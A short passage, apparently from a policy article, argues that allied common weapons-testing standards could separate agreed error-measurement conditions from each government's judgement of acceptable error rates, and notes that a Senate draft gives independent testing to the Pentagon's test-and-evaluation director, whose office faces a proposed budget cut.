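Common test standards look more promising if states separate measurement from judgement. They could agree on the conditions for measuring a weapon's errors, and each government would then decide whether the error rate was acceptable. *ARMOR 2025* already records which document supports each answer, so a version for allies could also record each country's answer to the same question.

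Someone independent still has to run the tests. The Senate committee's draft gives that job to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.
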